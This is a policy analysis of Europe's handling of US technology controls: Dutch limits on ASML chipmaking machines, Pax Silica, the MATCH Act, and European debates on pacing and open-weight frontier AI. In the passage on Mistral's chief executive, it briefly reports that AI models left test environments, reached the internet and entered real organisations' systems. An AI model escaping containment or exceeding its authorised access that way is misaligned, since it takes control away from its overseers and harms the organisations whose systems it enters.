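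The Swiss government might not need a legal order to block an open release of Apertus, because it could attach conditions to the public money and computing time that EPFL and ETH Zurich depend on. The universities could resist, since the Swiss constitution protects academic freedom, but they would be opposing their main funder.

The United Kingdom has no general AI law either. In July 2024 its government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to stop a release.

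British ministers could use export law to block an open release, and they can change that law by order, without a new act of parliament. They did so in April 2024 to control quantum computers and some chip technology. Section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002 restricts orders that interfere with "the making of information generally available to the public", unless the interference is necessary and goes no further than it must. This is clearer than the EU's rules because it addresses publication directly. It protects developers who want to publish, but a minister with good evidence of danger could still lawfully stop the upload.

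## How has Europe responded to US chip controls on China?

The Netherlands has restricted exports of chipmaking machines in four steps since 2019. Each step followed American pressure or a new American rule, but each was a Dutch decision, usually later and narrower than the United States wanted. In 2026 the Dutch government and the European Commission joined Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI and chip supply chains. Both oppose the MATCH Act, a US bill that would apply American controls to Dutch machines if the Dutch did not match them. This is the clearest case of how Europe reacts when the United States asks it to join an American technology limit, but it mostly concerns one country and one company, and machines are much easier to control than model weights.

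### What ASML makes

The company is ASML, which also owns part of Mistral. It makes lithography machines, which print the patterns of a chip's circuits, layer by layer, onto a disc of silicon coated with light-sensitive material. The finest pattern a machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its optics:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process and cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure.

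Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, or longer in older models. The best are immersion machines, in which a thin film of water between the lens and the silicon raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. Their limit is therefore 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, so their limit is about 10 nanometres even with a numerical aperture of only 0.33.

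EUV light is very hard to produce and handle. A laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, and each droplet becomes a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb it, so the process takes place in a vacuum, with mirrors instead of lenses. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

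ASML has more competition in DUV. Nikon of Japan also makes immersion machines, and Canon makes older types. Chinese manufacturers are trying to catch up.

A chipmaker without EUV can still print fine patterns by splitting each one into several DUV exposures, though this is slower and produces more faulty chips. Taiwan's TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way in 2018, and China's SMIC made a similar processor for a Huawei phone in 2023. American officials therefore want to restrict DUV machines as well.

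### The Dutch controls, 2019 to 2025

EUV machines are on the EU's common list of dual-use goods, so ASML needs a licence to sell one outside the EU, and the Dutch government decides on each application. It granted a licence for a Chinese customer in 2018. The first Trump administration lobbied hard against the sale, and the licence expired in mid-2019 before ASML had shipped the machine. The Dutch government did not renew the licence, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

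The Netherlands next restricted exports of the most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) chipmaking machines. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted American exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, and then pressed the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. The Dutch trade minister announced the new licensing rules in March, and they took effect in September.

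| Dutch step | Machines | American step before it |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2019: export licence lapses | EUV | Lobbying in 2018 and 2019 |
| 1 September 2023: new licence requirement | Immersion DUV, from the NXT:2000i upwards | Controls of October 2022, understanding of January 2023 |
| 7 September 2024: requirement extended | Two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | US rule of October 2023 on the same models |
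| 1 April 2025: requirement extended | Some measuring and inspection equipment | New US controls of December 2024 |

The Dutch government also once tightened its controls ahead of its own timetable. Existing licences let ASML ship some newly restricted machines until the end of 2023, but at the turn of the year the company disclosed that the government had partly revoked one of them, affecting a few customers in China. Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked for the change.

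The rules of 2023 and later are national measures under the EU's dual-use regulation, so neither the European Commission nor the other member states had to approve them. They apply to exports to any country outside the EU, and the original announcement did not name China. They require licences but do not ban sales, so officials can approve a machine for a factory in South Korea and refuse the same model to one in Shanghai. The position is broadly the same in 2026. China gets no EUV machines, needs a licence for the immersion models listed above and can buy simpler DUV machines freely.

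### How American law reached Dutch machines

American export law can cover a machine built in the Netherlands in two main ways. One is the de minimis rule, under which a foreign product needs a US licence if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, normally 25 percent for China. Reuters reported in 2020 that US officials had considered using this rule to stop the EUV sale, but that the machine contained too little American content. They had to persuade the Dutch government instead.

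The other is the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that a foreign company makes with certain American technology or software, even if they contain few or no American parts. The law also restricts what American citizens and residents may do abroad. When the controls of October 2022 took effect, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

A year later the United States lowered the de minimis share to zero for some immersion machines going to advanced Chinese factories, so a single controlled American part was enough to bring a machine under US export rules. ASML could hardly avoid such parts, because it makes its light sources in San Diego. The change affected the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which the Dutch rules had left out. The zero share did not apply if the exporting country controlled the same machines itself.

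The Dutch government first let the American rule stand, and ASML obeyed it. In September 2024 the government took back the licensing decisions by adding both models, which it had originally left out, to its own control list. ASML would again apply for licences to the Dutch government instead of the US government. The company called this a technical change and expected no effect on its earnings.

In December 2024 the United States used the foreign direct product rule to restrict more foreign-made chipmaking tools, but it exempted the Netherlands, Japan and some other allies. Allies with their own export controls could thus prevent the American rule from applying to their companies.

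### Sales to China before and after

ASML's sales to China rose sharply after the Dutch controls began:

| Year | ASML's total sales | Sales to China | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €18.6 billion | €2.7 billion | 15% |
| 2022 | €21.2 billion | €2.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | €27.6 billion | €7.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | €28.3 billion | €10.2 billion | 36% |
| 2025 | €32.7 billion | – | nearly a third |
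| 2026 | – | – | about 20% (company forecast) |

China's share of ASML's new-machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, just as the Dutch rule took effect. Some customers were probably buying early because they expected tighter controls. ASML's explanation, which is compatible with early buying, was that it was filling old Chinese orders, mostly for machines that make less advanced chips, while customers elsewhere delayed theirs.

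The controls did not stop the boom, but China still has no EUV machines, and it might have bought even more DUV machines without the licensing rules. The figures do show that compliance has so far cost the Netherlands less than it might seem. The Dutch government has never had to choose between following American wishes and keeping most of ASML's business in China, though the MATCH Act could force that choice.

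### Joining Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI needs, and to make its partners less dependent on China. The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign. Greece, Finland and Sweden joined individually, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*, while France called the project an attempt to colonise Europe.

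On 27 March 2026 the member states' representatives failed to authorise the Commission to negotiate entry to Pax Silica, the US-led chip alliance. Agence Europe's *France requests more time to authorise European Commission* reports that France would have voted against. The French delegation answered that seven other countries shared its position, according to Agence Europe's *France disputes that it is only EU country behind postponement* (2026). They wanted clarification and objected to American unwillingness to negotiate. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands firmly favoured joining because they wanted the EU to present a united front to Washington, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*.

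The doubters won written assurances from the Commission. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* quotes a Commission statement that the declaration is "not legally binding" and does not affect the EU's regulatory autonomy or export controls under the dual-use regulation. The Commission promised to consult the Council regularly and preserve European unity, since some governments feared that Washington would try to divide them. It also intended to seek confirmation that Europe could buy advanced American chips without export restrictions.

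National ambassadors then approved membership without discussion on 3 June, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed in Washington on 23 June. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Commission signed for the EU the same day. The EU's signature came less than three months after the failed vote. The Commission published its announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), on 25 June.

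It managed this partly because the declaration is not a treaty. An article on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog (2026) explains that non-binding declarations fall outside the EU's treaty procedure. The article describes this as a structural problem in how the EU joins US-designed frameworks. A pledge on open-weight models could follow the same route, but it would not bind Mistral.

### The San Francisco Declaration

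By November the United States wanted to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. EU governments complained about vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and risks to their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

The San Francisco Declaration defines "sensitive technologies" broadly. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the term includes goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors could give those actors military advantages or "undue economic leverage". The declaration also calls for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect such technologies. The weights of a very capable model could easily fit this definition, so Washington might cite the declaration against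 a European open release, though that was not its purpose.

Some governments wanted clearer, more objective criteria because they feared Washington could use loose ones to demand new restrictions, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网. They had recent reason to worry because the Biden administration's January 2025 rule, since withdrawn, would have given some EU countries better access to advanced chips than others.

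The Trump administration wanted the term "superintelligence" in the text. The dispute over it was partly legal, because the AI Act regulates "AI" and a second term could cause confusion about what the EU had accepted. The Commission asked for a clarification, and the final text has a footnote saying that for some participants "Super Intelligence" means artificial intelligence.

Ten countries signed the declaration in San Francisco on 15 November, including the United Kingdom but no EU country. The member states had authorised negotiations only four days earlier, and the Commission did not get permission to sign in time. 观察者网 reported that American officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign later that week, but it is not clear whether they did. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration creates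 no trade bans or treaty obligations, so a late signature would have little legal effect.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, US senators introduced the bipartisan Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The bill would cover more DUV machines than the Dutch rules do and tighten the rules on maintaining machines that Chinese factories already own.

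American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research cannot sell China some equipment that foreign competitors still can, and the bill's sponsors say they want a level playing field. They also think the existing controls cover too little. In October 2025 the House of Representatives' select committee on China reported that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest toolmakers in 2024, two thirds more than in 2022. Most of these sales were legal. The reports about Nvidia and the possible smuggling of its chips to China have since increased support for the bill.

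ASML replies that more restrictions would push Chinese companies to develop their own machines sooner. This is plausible in the long run, though ASML has an obvious interest in saying so. In the short run, the bill could hurt Chinese chipmakers badly, because lithography machines need spare parts and skilled maintenance. It could hurt others too, and Gore-Langton compares the danger to the shortages carmakers suffered in 2025, when China blocked exports of chips made by Nexperia, a company based in the Netherlands.

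Estimates of what ASML could lose are rough. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. The Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad estimated that the machines concerned account for about a fifth of ASML's expected 2026 revenue. This is probably an upper limit, because ASML expects the same share from all its business in China. ASML also earned €3.3 billion worldwide from maintaining and upgrading machines in the third quarter of 2026, more than a quarter of its sales.

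The Dutch government objects above all to the reach of the US MATCH Act. It formally rejected the bill in November, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), and a foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that he was working with the Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. He said that if it became law, the Netherlands would ask Washington not to enforce it and would work with the EU to limit the damage, including by considering countermeasures. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays these remarks from Reuters and Bloomberg. Sjoerdsma also complained that the United States still allows some advanced AI chips into China while demanding more of its allies.

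Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, has taken the same side. He called the EU's export controls "effective" and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe* (2026). If true, that would answer the US accusation in June that one of ASML's most advanced machines had reached China, which ASML denies and for which nobody has published evidence. But the bill's sponsors object mainly to machines that ASML may legally sell, which his claim does not address.

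By June the bill had cleared a committee. According to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on 8 December, the bill's supporters hope to pass it with the annual defence bill, but Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considers it too broad and says it may have to wait until 2027. Sjoerdsma planned to be in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against it. Even if the bill is delayed, Gallego expects enough support in Congress for restricting exports of advanced chip technology to China.

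### Does the record show a pattern?

On this evidence, Europe complies with American technology limits late, partly and under its own law, and it resists when Washington tries to apply American law directly. The Dutch rules of 2023 and their 2024 extension each took effect about eleven months after the corresponding American rules, while the 2025 extension took four months.

The first case is an exception, because the Dutch government held back the EUV machine in 2019, before the United States had any rule that could stop the sale. The restriction was complete and has lasted seven years. It also cost relatively little, since Chinese customers had not yet received any of these machines and ASML could sell all it made to others. The Dutch may have restricted DUV machines later and less fully because much more money was involved.

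Europe's resistance to extraterritorial control is also weaker than it sounds. When the United States imposed such a control in October 2023, ASML complied and the Dutch government later adopted the same control, so Washington got the result it wanted even though European governments objected to the method. If the MATCH Act passes, this might happen again, with the Dutch government tightening its rules just enough within the 150 days to keep the Commerce Department from intervening.

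American pressure may not be the only reason for the Dutch licensing rules on chipmaking machines. Dutch intelligence services have called China the greatest threat to the country's economic security, and the government justified the rules with the risk that the machines could help make advanced weapons. It might have restricted some of them without American pressure, but the two motives are hard to separate because both favored restrictions.

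Older disputes suggest that Europe's success in resisting American sanctions depends on how much its companies would lose by defying them. In June 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from delivering American-designed equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The French and British governments told their companies to deliver it anyway, and Reagan lifted the sanctions that November. In 2018 the first Trump administration restored sanctions on foreign companies that did business with Iran. The EU answered with its blocking statute, a law that forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions. Total and most other large companies still left Iran, because access to the American market and banking system mattered more to them.

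ASML's position is more like Total's. It cannot quickly replace the light sources it makes in California, so a European order to ignore American law would leave it caught between two governments. The EU's anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, also allows it to respond to economic pressure with tariffs and other trade restrictions. These would fall on the United States rather than ASML, but European governments would have to accept the risk of a wider trade conflict.

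### How weights differ from machines

A control on EUV machines needs the cooperation of ASML and the Dutch government, which licenses its exports. Many developers in China, the United States and Europe could supply open model weights, but a US–China release limit would reduce that number. If it left Mistral with the strongest open-weight model, the French government's position would be similar to the Dutch government's with ASML.

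Delivery is another difference. An early EUV machine filled about 40 freight containers, and ASML takes months to build and ship one. A licensing officer has plenty of time to stop it. At two bytes per parameter, Large 4's files take up about 2.1 terabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, they could be online in

2.1 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second ≈ 17,000 seconds,

or less than five hours. After that there is no shipment left to stop, and no way to choose the customers. The Dutch government can allow a sale to Taiwan and refuse one to China, whereas published weights are available in both.

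Late or partial compliance is therefore much less useful for weights than for chipmaking machines. During an eleven-month delay, ASML could deliver only a limited number of DUV machines to China, and each could produce only a limited number of chips. If a European government took eleven months to adopt a limit on open releases, a developer could publish a model above that limit in the meantime, and one release would be enough to make the weights available to anyone.

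The MATCH Act could affect machines that ASML sold years ago, because their owners still depend on its engineers and parts. Such controls on servicing have no equivalent for open-weight models either, because a downloaded model needs no maintenance.

The United States would have some of the same leverage, though. The Dutch machines depend on light sources from San Diego, and although weights contain no American components, Mistral trains its models on Nvidia's chips. A US rule from January 2025, since withdrawn, would have claimed authority over the weights of some closed models that foreign companies trained on such chips, and a later rule could cover published weights too. Washington could also limit the supply of chips, which is why the Commission wanted an assurance about them when it joined Pax Silica.

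The United States has started to control AI models as well as chips. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, cites the order against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable as an example of "somewhat erratic" American export controls. It adds that Washington has debated restricting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. If a similar restriction applied to a European model, its developer would lose customers, but anyone willing to break the rule could still get the files.

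The EU has opened talks with the United States on a technology dialogue that should cover frontier models and chip supply chains. An EU spokesman set one condition: "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation" (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

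## What do Europeans say about limiting frontier AI?

In September 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen supported slowing frontier AI development, and leaders of eight EU countries called for mandatory testing and international oversight. Their proposals concern how companies build and test AI, and the leaders' joint text does not mention open weights. Mistral has no plans to slow down. The politicians and Mistral both fear depending on American AI, and that fear grew in June, when a US order cut Europeans off from two of Anthropic's models.

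### Von der Leyen on pacing

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the frontier, which means deliberately controlling how fast the most advanced AI improves. They worried most about AI that automates AI research, because models that help build their successors might improve faster than anyone can learn to control them. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged laboratories to slow down.

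In her annual State of the Union speech to the European Parliament on 16 September, Commission president von der Leyen said that the heads of the most advanced companies wanted to slow down on self-improving models. She added, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." She also warned that such models could make hacking possible on a new scale, according to *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026).

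Her concrete promises were modest. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), an official summary of the speech, lists two measures against AI's risks. The Commission will invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how Europe can support the industry's own pacing efforts, and keep working with like-minded partners on testing, verification and early warning. The summary does not mention open models. Soares and Jahangir describe the invited laboratories as leading American ones, which would leave out Mistral and the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open weights.

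Pacing, which slows AI development, is a different policy from a release limit, which keeps powerful weights off the internet. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to stop using AI to improve AI, Mistral could still publish a model ten months behind theirs. Under a release limit alone, closed laboratories could still improve their models as fast as they liked. A politician who supports pacing has not committed to supporting a release limit, though both policies need similar tests and some agreement about which capabilities are dangerous.

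Europeans criticized the speech for several reasons. Cori Crider, director of the Future of Tech Institute, disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails while the Commission was helping the industry weaken the EU's digital rules. His complaint applies less to frontier models, because the Digital Omnibus seems to have left the AI Act's requirements for them unchanged.

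Risto Uuk, who leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a group that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, welcomed von der Leyen's directness. But he told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a plan for a system that nobody can show is under human control. Such a plan is hardest to make for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights after release.

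### The leaders' call at the United Nations

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, took a similar view. He told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if three arms manufacturers had announced that they were losing control of their products, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, then drafted an appeal to other leaders and launched it on 21 September, just before the UN General Assembly began its debates.

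The text is short. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation".
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted testing.
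3. UN members should consider founding a global body that would set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The first signatories came from 20 countries, eight of them in the EU: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Von der Leyen signed for the Commission.

The call does not mention open weights, but two of its requests would affect them. Publishing an open-weight model effectively deploys it, so any mandatory test would have to come before the upload. The evaluators would also need enough access to fine-tune the model, since users will do the same. The third request comes closest to a release limit because it refers to capability thresholds. But the proposed institution would do no more than convene governments when a model crossed a threshold, and the call does not specify what they should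 do next.

In another passage, the leaders say they want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", which could support the opposite policy. Kenya and South Africa also signed, and a country without large data centres of its own could argue that free, downloadable models are the cheapest way to narrow that gap.

The United States and China did not sign the text, so The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) questions whether global rules could work. France, Switzerland and the United Kingdom were not among the first signatories either. Mistral and Apertus, which develop the largest European open-weight models outside Germany, are therefore in countries whose leaders did not initially back even this mild text.

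### France, Germany and the Netherlands

Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* drew attention to France's absence from the list, but that absence does not show that France opposes oversight. On 25 September, four days after the launch, President Emmanuel Macron called for an international organisation for AI while appearing with Pope Leo XIV in Paris, according to Noovo Info's *IA* (2026), an AFP report. He may have preferred an initiative of his own.

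That initiative, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), came from the French president's office on 9 November. It opens by describing an interest in advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms.

Unless Mistral stops publishing weights, it can keep such a promise only for the models it runs itself, because it cannot switch off the copies of Large 4 that others have downloaded.

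The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) said the Paris Call lacked enforcement power, Stanciuc reports. CeSIA prefers firm prohibitions. In September 2025, CeSIA, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on things AI must never do by the end of 2026, a deadline they are about to miss.

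Macron's other priority is independence. On 22 September he asked for an alternative model of AI to avoid depending on the United States and China, according to Estado de Minas' *Macron pede um modelo alternativo de IA* (2026). France is therefore likely to support international oversight only if the rules leave room for French developers.

Germany's position is less clear. Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed the leaders' call, but Germany had earlier joined France in pressing for a higher compute threshold in the AI Act to spare their companies. These positions are consistent if the German government sees frontier AI as something Americans make and Europeans need protection from. They would conflict if a German developer such as Black Forest Labs reached the frontier of general-purpose models.

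The Dutch government was a more active supporter. Prime Minister Rob Jetten signed the call, and his government published it on 22 September, by which time 21 countries had joined, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Netherlands also opposed the MATCH Act that autumn, so it supports common rules on dangerous technology but rejects rules that Washington imposes by itself. The Dutch could see a US–China release limit as either kind of rule, depending on whether anyone consulted them.

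EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin on 13 November with Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who warns that people may lose control of AI. According to Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry* (2026), they discussed how to build a European industry while making sure that the technology develops responsibly.

### Mensch's case against slowing down

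Mensch had already told CNBC on 29 September that the American safety debate was "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", according to Constantin (2026) in *'A cover for the negligence'*. CNBC reported that Mistral has no plans to slow the development of its advanced models.

Mensch bases his argument on the summer's incidents. He said that AI agents behave unpredictably when they have many tools, so companies need systems that contain them, and that Mistral supplies its business customers with monitoring. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic failed to contain their agents and then presented their own carelessness as a danger of AI in general, so a developer with better precautions would have no reason to stop.

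This argument has some merit. The OpenAI model got into Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's own test, and Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models reached the internet during tests and entered real organisations' systems. Better isolation might have prevented all of these incidents. But negligence is usually a reason for regulation. In *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), Mark Brakel, FLI's global policy director, uses the same incidents to argue that companies cannot police themselves and need independent, binding oversight.

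Mensch's remedy is also weakest for Mistral's open-weight models, which set the company apart. Mistral can monitor agents that run on its own servers or under a contract with a bank, but someone who downloads Large 4 can run it without any monitoring. If capable agents depend on containment to be safe, publishing the weights of a much stronger one is risky because the developer gives up control over how it is contained.

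Some Americans share his suspicion. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, wrote to technology companies, "Stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic." A slowdown that applied to everyone would preserve the leaders' advantage, so Anthropic and OpenAI might gain from it. But Mistral would gain from a slowdown that applied only to those two companies. Its Large 4 model was an estimated 11 to 14 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index at the end of October. If the leading laboratories halved their usual progress to 7 points a year and Mistral improved by 14 a year, the gap would close in about a year and a half to two years.

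Mensch told CNBC that the American lead was "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next generation of models would close the gap very significantly. The lead is about ten months, which partly supports his view, but Mistral Large 4 scores less than half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's general index.

His plans matter more for a release limit than his opinion of his rivals. Mistral intends to increase its computing capacity sixfold over the next year. Training Large 4 probably took 1.5 to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP over two months. Six times as much would be

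6 × (1.5 to 2 × 10²⁵) ≈ 0.9 to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

which is about the level of the hypothetical ceiling of 10²⁶. Mistral will need part of the new capacity to serve customers, but it could make up for that by training for longer. By late 2027, then, a company that refuses to slow down may be able to train a model that such a ceiling would cover.

### What supporters of limits want instead

Brakel calls the leaders' statement and the American companies' offer to accept on-site inspectors "excellent first steps". He wants governments to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement until researchers know how to make it safe. He also warns governments not to give the companies a liability shield in return for their cooperation.

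For a release limit, Brakel's most useful proposal is investment in hardware verification, methods of checking from the chips themselves what a data centre is computing. He says this could make a future deal between the United States and China possible. As described earlier, inspectors cannot tell from a published file how many tokens a developer used for training, and hardware verification would help with that problem. It would not help against a developer outside the deal unless that developer's government agreed to the same checks.

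Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, sees the invitation to the laboratories as a sign that Europe wants to help govern frontier AI. But she cautions that people gain expertise, including the skill to evaluate models, by working near the frontier, so Europe needs enough technical depth of its own. Regulators who want to judge Mistral's safety tests therefore need people with the kind of experience gained at companies like Mistral.

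More than 60 civil society organisations and experts go much further, calling for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. If it stopped all frontier training, a moratorium would gradually make a separate release limit less necessary, because developers would have no new frontier models to publish. But it would need the agreement of the same governments that have not managed to agree on narrower measures.

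Opinion polls suggest the public would accept strict rules. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 87 percent of Britons supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release, and 60 percent supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. In a Eurobarometer survey published the next month, 84 percent of EU citizens said AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and transparency. Both surveys predate the events of 2026. The questions were also not about publishing weights, and people who want proof of safety may also want a model that no foreign government can take away.

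### The fear of losing access

In June, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, wrote on 30 June in Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026) that "Europe is becoming a digital colony between two AI empires".

The order had its greatest effect on the argument for open weights, because customers had just experienced a danger that had previously been theoretical. Its effect on what they buy is difficult to measure, as nobody seems to have published figures that separate it from the general growth in demand. Mistral raised €3 billion in September, and Microsoft's July letter in favour of open weights attracted more than 200 signatories, but investors and companies had other reasons for both.

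In a LinkedIn post in early July, Mensch urged companies to adopt open models, arguing that closed providers were gaining "immense leverage" over their customers. He wrote that these providers insist on keeping customers' data, learn from it, and then compete with the most successful customers. Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, finds some support for the claim about data but notes that Mensch gave no evidence that providers use customers' information to decide which of them to compete with. His advice also favored Mistral's own products.

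The June order is a better argument for open weights than for European AI. If a hospital in Lyon replaces Claude with a closed model from Mistral, the US government can no longer switch off the hospital's AI directly, but Mistral can, and perhaps the French government can too. A downloaded open-weight model avoids both risks, even if a Chinese company made it.

Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, draws a more moderate lesson. In a speech at Chatham House, *AI and a Case for European Confidence* (Valtonen), she compares computing capacity to the grain, fuel and medicine that Finland keeps in reserve. She says Europe does not need to own every part of the technology, but it must "ensure that no critical piece can simply be switched off". She adds that people should not overestimate the risk, because suppliers who face competition have a strong reason not to cut customers off.

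That reassurance applies more to commercial decisions than to the government order in June, when Anthropic stopped serving its customers despite strong incentives to continue.

Valtonen does not mention open weights, but weights that anyone can download make two of her aims easier to achieve. She wants countries to be able to run essential systems under their own authority or that of trusted partners, and she wants independent researchers to help evaluate advanced models. She also rejects "the illusion that every risk can be prohibited in advance", although Finland's president had helped start the call for control. A Finnish government could support testing and still be reluctant to forbid releases.

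Giorgos Verdi of Open Markets Institute Europe told Soares and Jahangir that the EU takes digital sovereignty more seriously than ever but has not effectively reduced its dependence. The Commission's main response so far is a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple the EU's computing capacity and increase demand for European cloud services.

### Should Europe build frontier models at all?

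Von der Leyen gave a second reason in September why Europe might accept limits more easily. She said Europe does not need to develop the frontier technology to gain the most from it. In 2025 she had called European AI essential to the continent's independence, and as late as May 2026 she said Europe had the "right conditions" to lead the world in AI, according to Szczepanski (2026) in *AI*. She now says European companies should concentrate on applying AI in factories, hospitals, farming and self-driving cars.

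The argument for this is mainly about cost. Valtonen points out that Meta will spend about $125 billion on chips this year, more than Britain or Germany spent on defence last year, and still struggles to catch up. Meta's chip spending is more than thirty times what Mistral raised in September. The head of Legora, a Swedish company that makes AI tools for lawyers, agrees with von der Leyen that the gains come from using the best models. A company like Legora can switch to whichever model is best that month and would gain little from a worse European one.

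Mensch answered on 15 October, in an essay called "Build or surrender", that leaving frontier models to the United States and China would be "a fundamental mistake" (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). Europe did the same with the internet and now pays American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year, or nearly €580 for each person in the EU. Whoever owns a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available. Five days later, Mensch warned that Europe would get "leftovers" and a trade deficit if its companies built only applications.

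Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, makes the same argument using the example of software engineering, where companies now spend on AI models part of the money that once went to engineers' salaries. He told Politico that without European models, that money will go to the United States.

Mensch also thinks Europe must act soon. In May he told a French parliamentary inquiry that the next two years would decide whether Europe keeps a meaningful share of AI's economic value, according to the French Tech Journal's *Europe Has Two Years To Stop Losing The AI Race*. He blamed a lack of investment, slow administration, expensive delays in energy supply and governments that do not use their own purchasing to help European companies. As a chief executive raising money, he has an obvious reason to say time is short. But if he is right, even a temporary limit would hurt European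 developers, because they could not make up the lost time afterwards.

Much of this dispute depends on whether competition will keep models cheap. If many companies sell similar models, none can charge much, and Europe can safely buy from them. In a reply to Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, one reader called this "A BIG IF" and said Europe should build models quickly even if they remain some steps behind the frontier.

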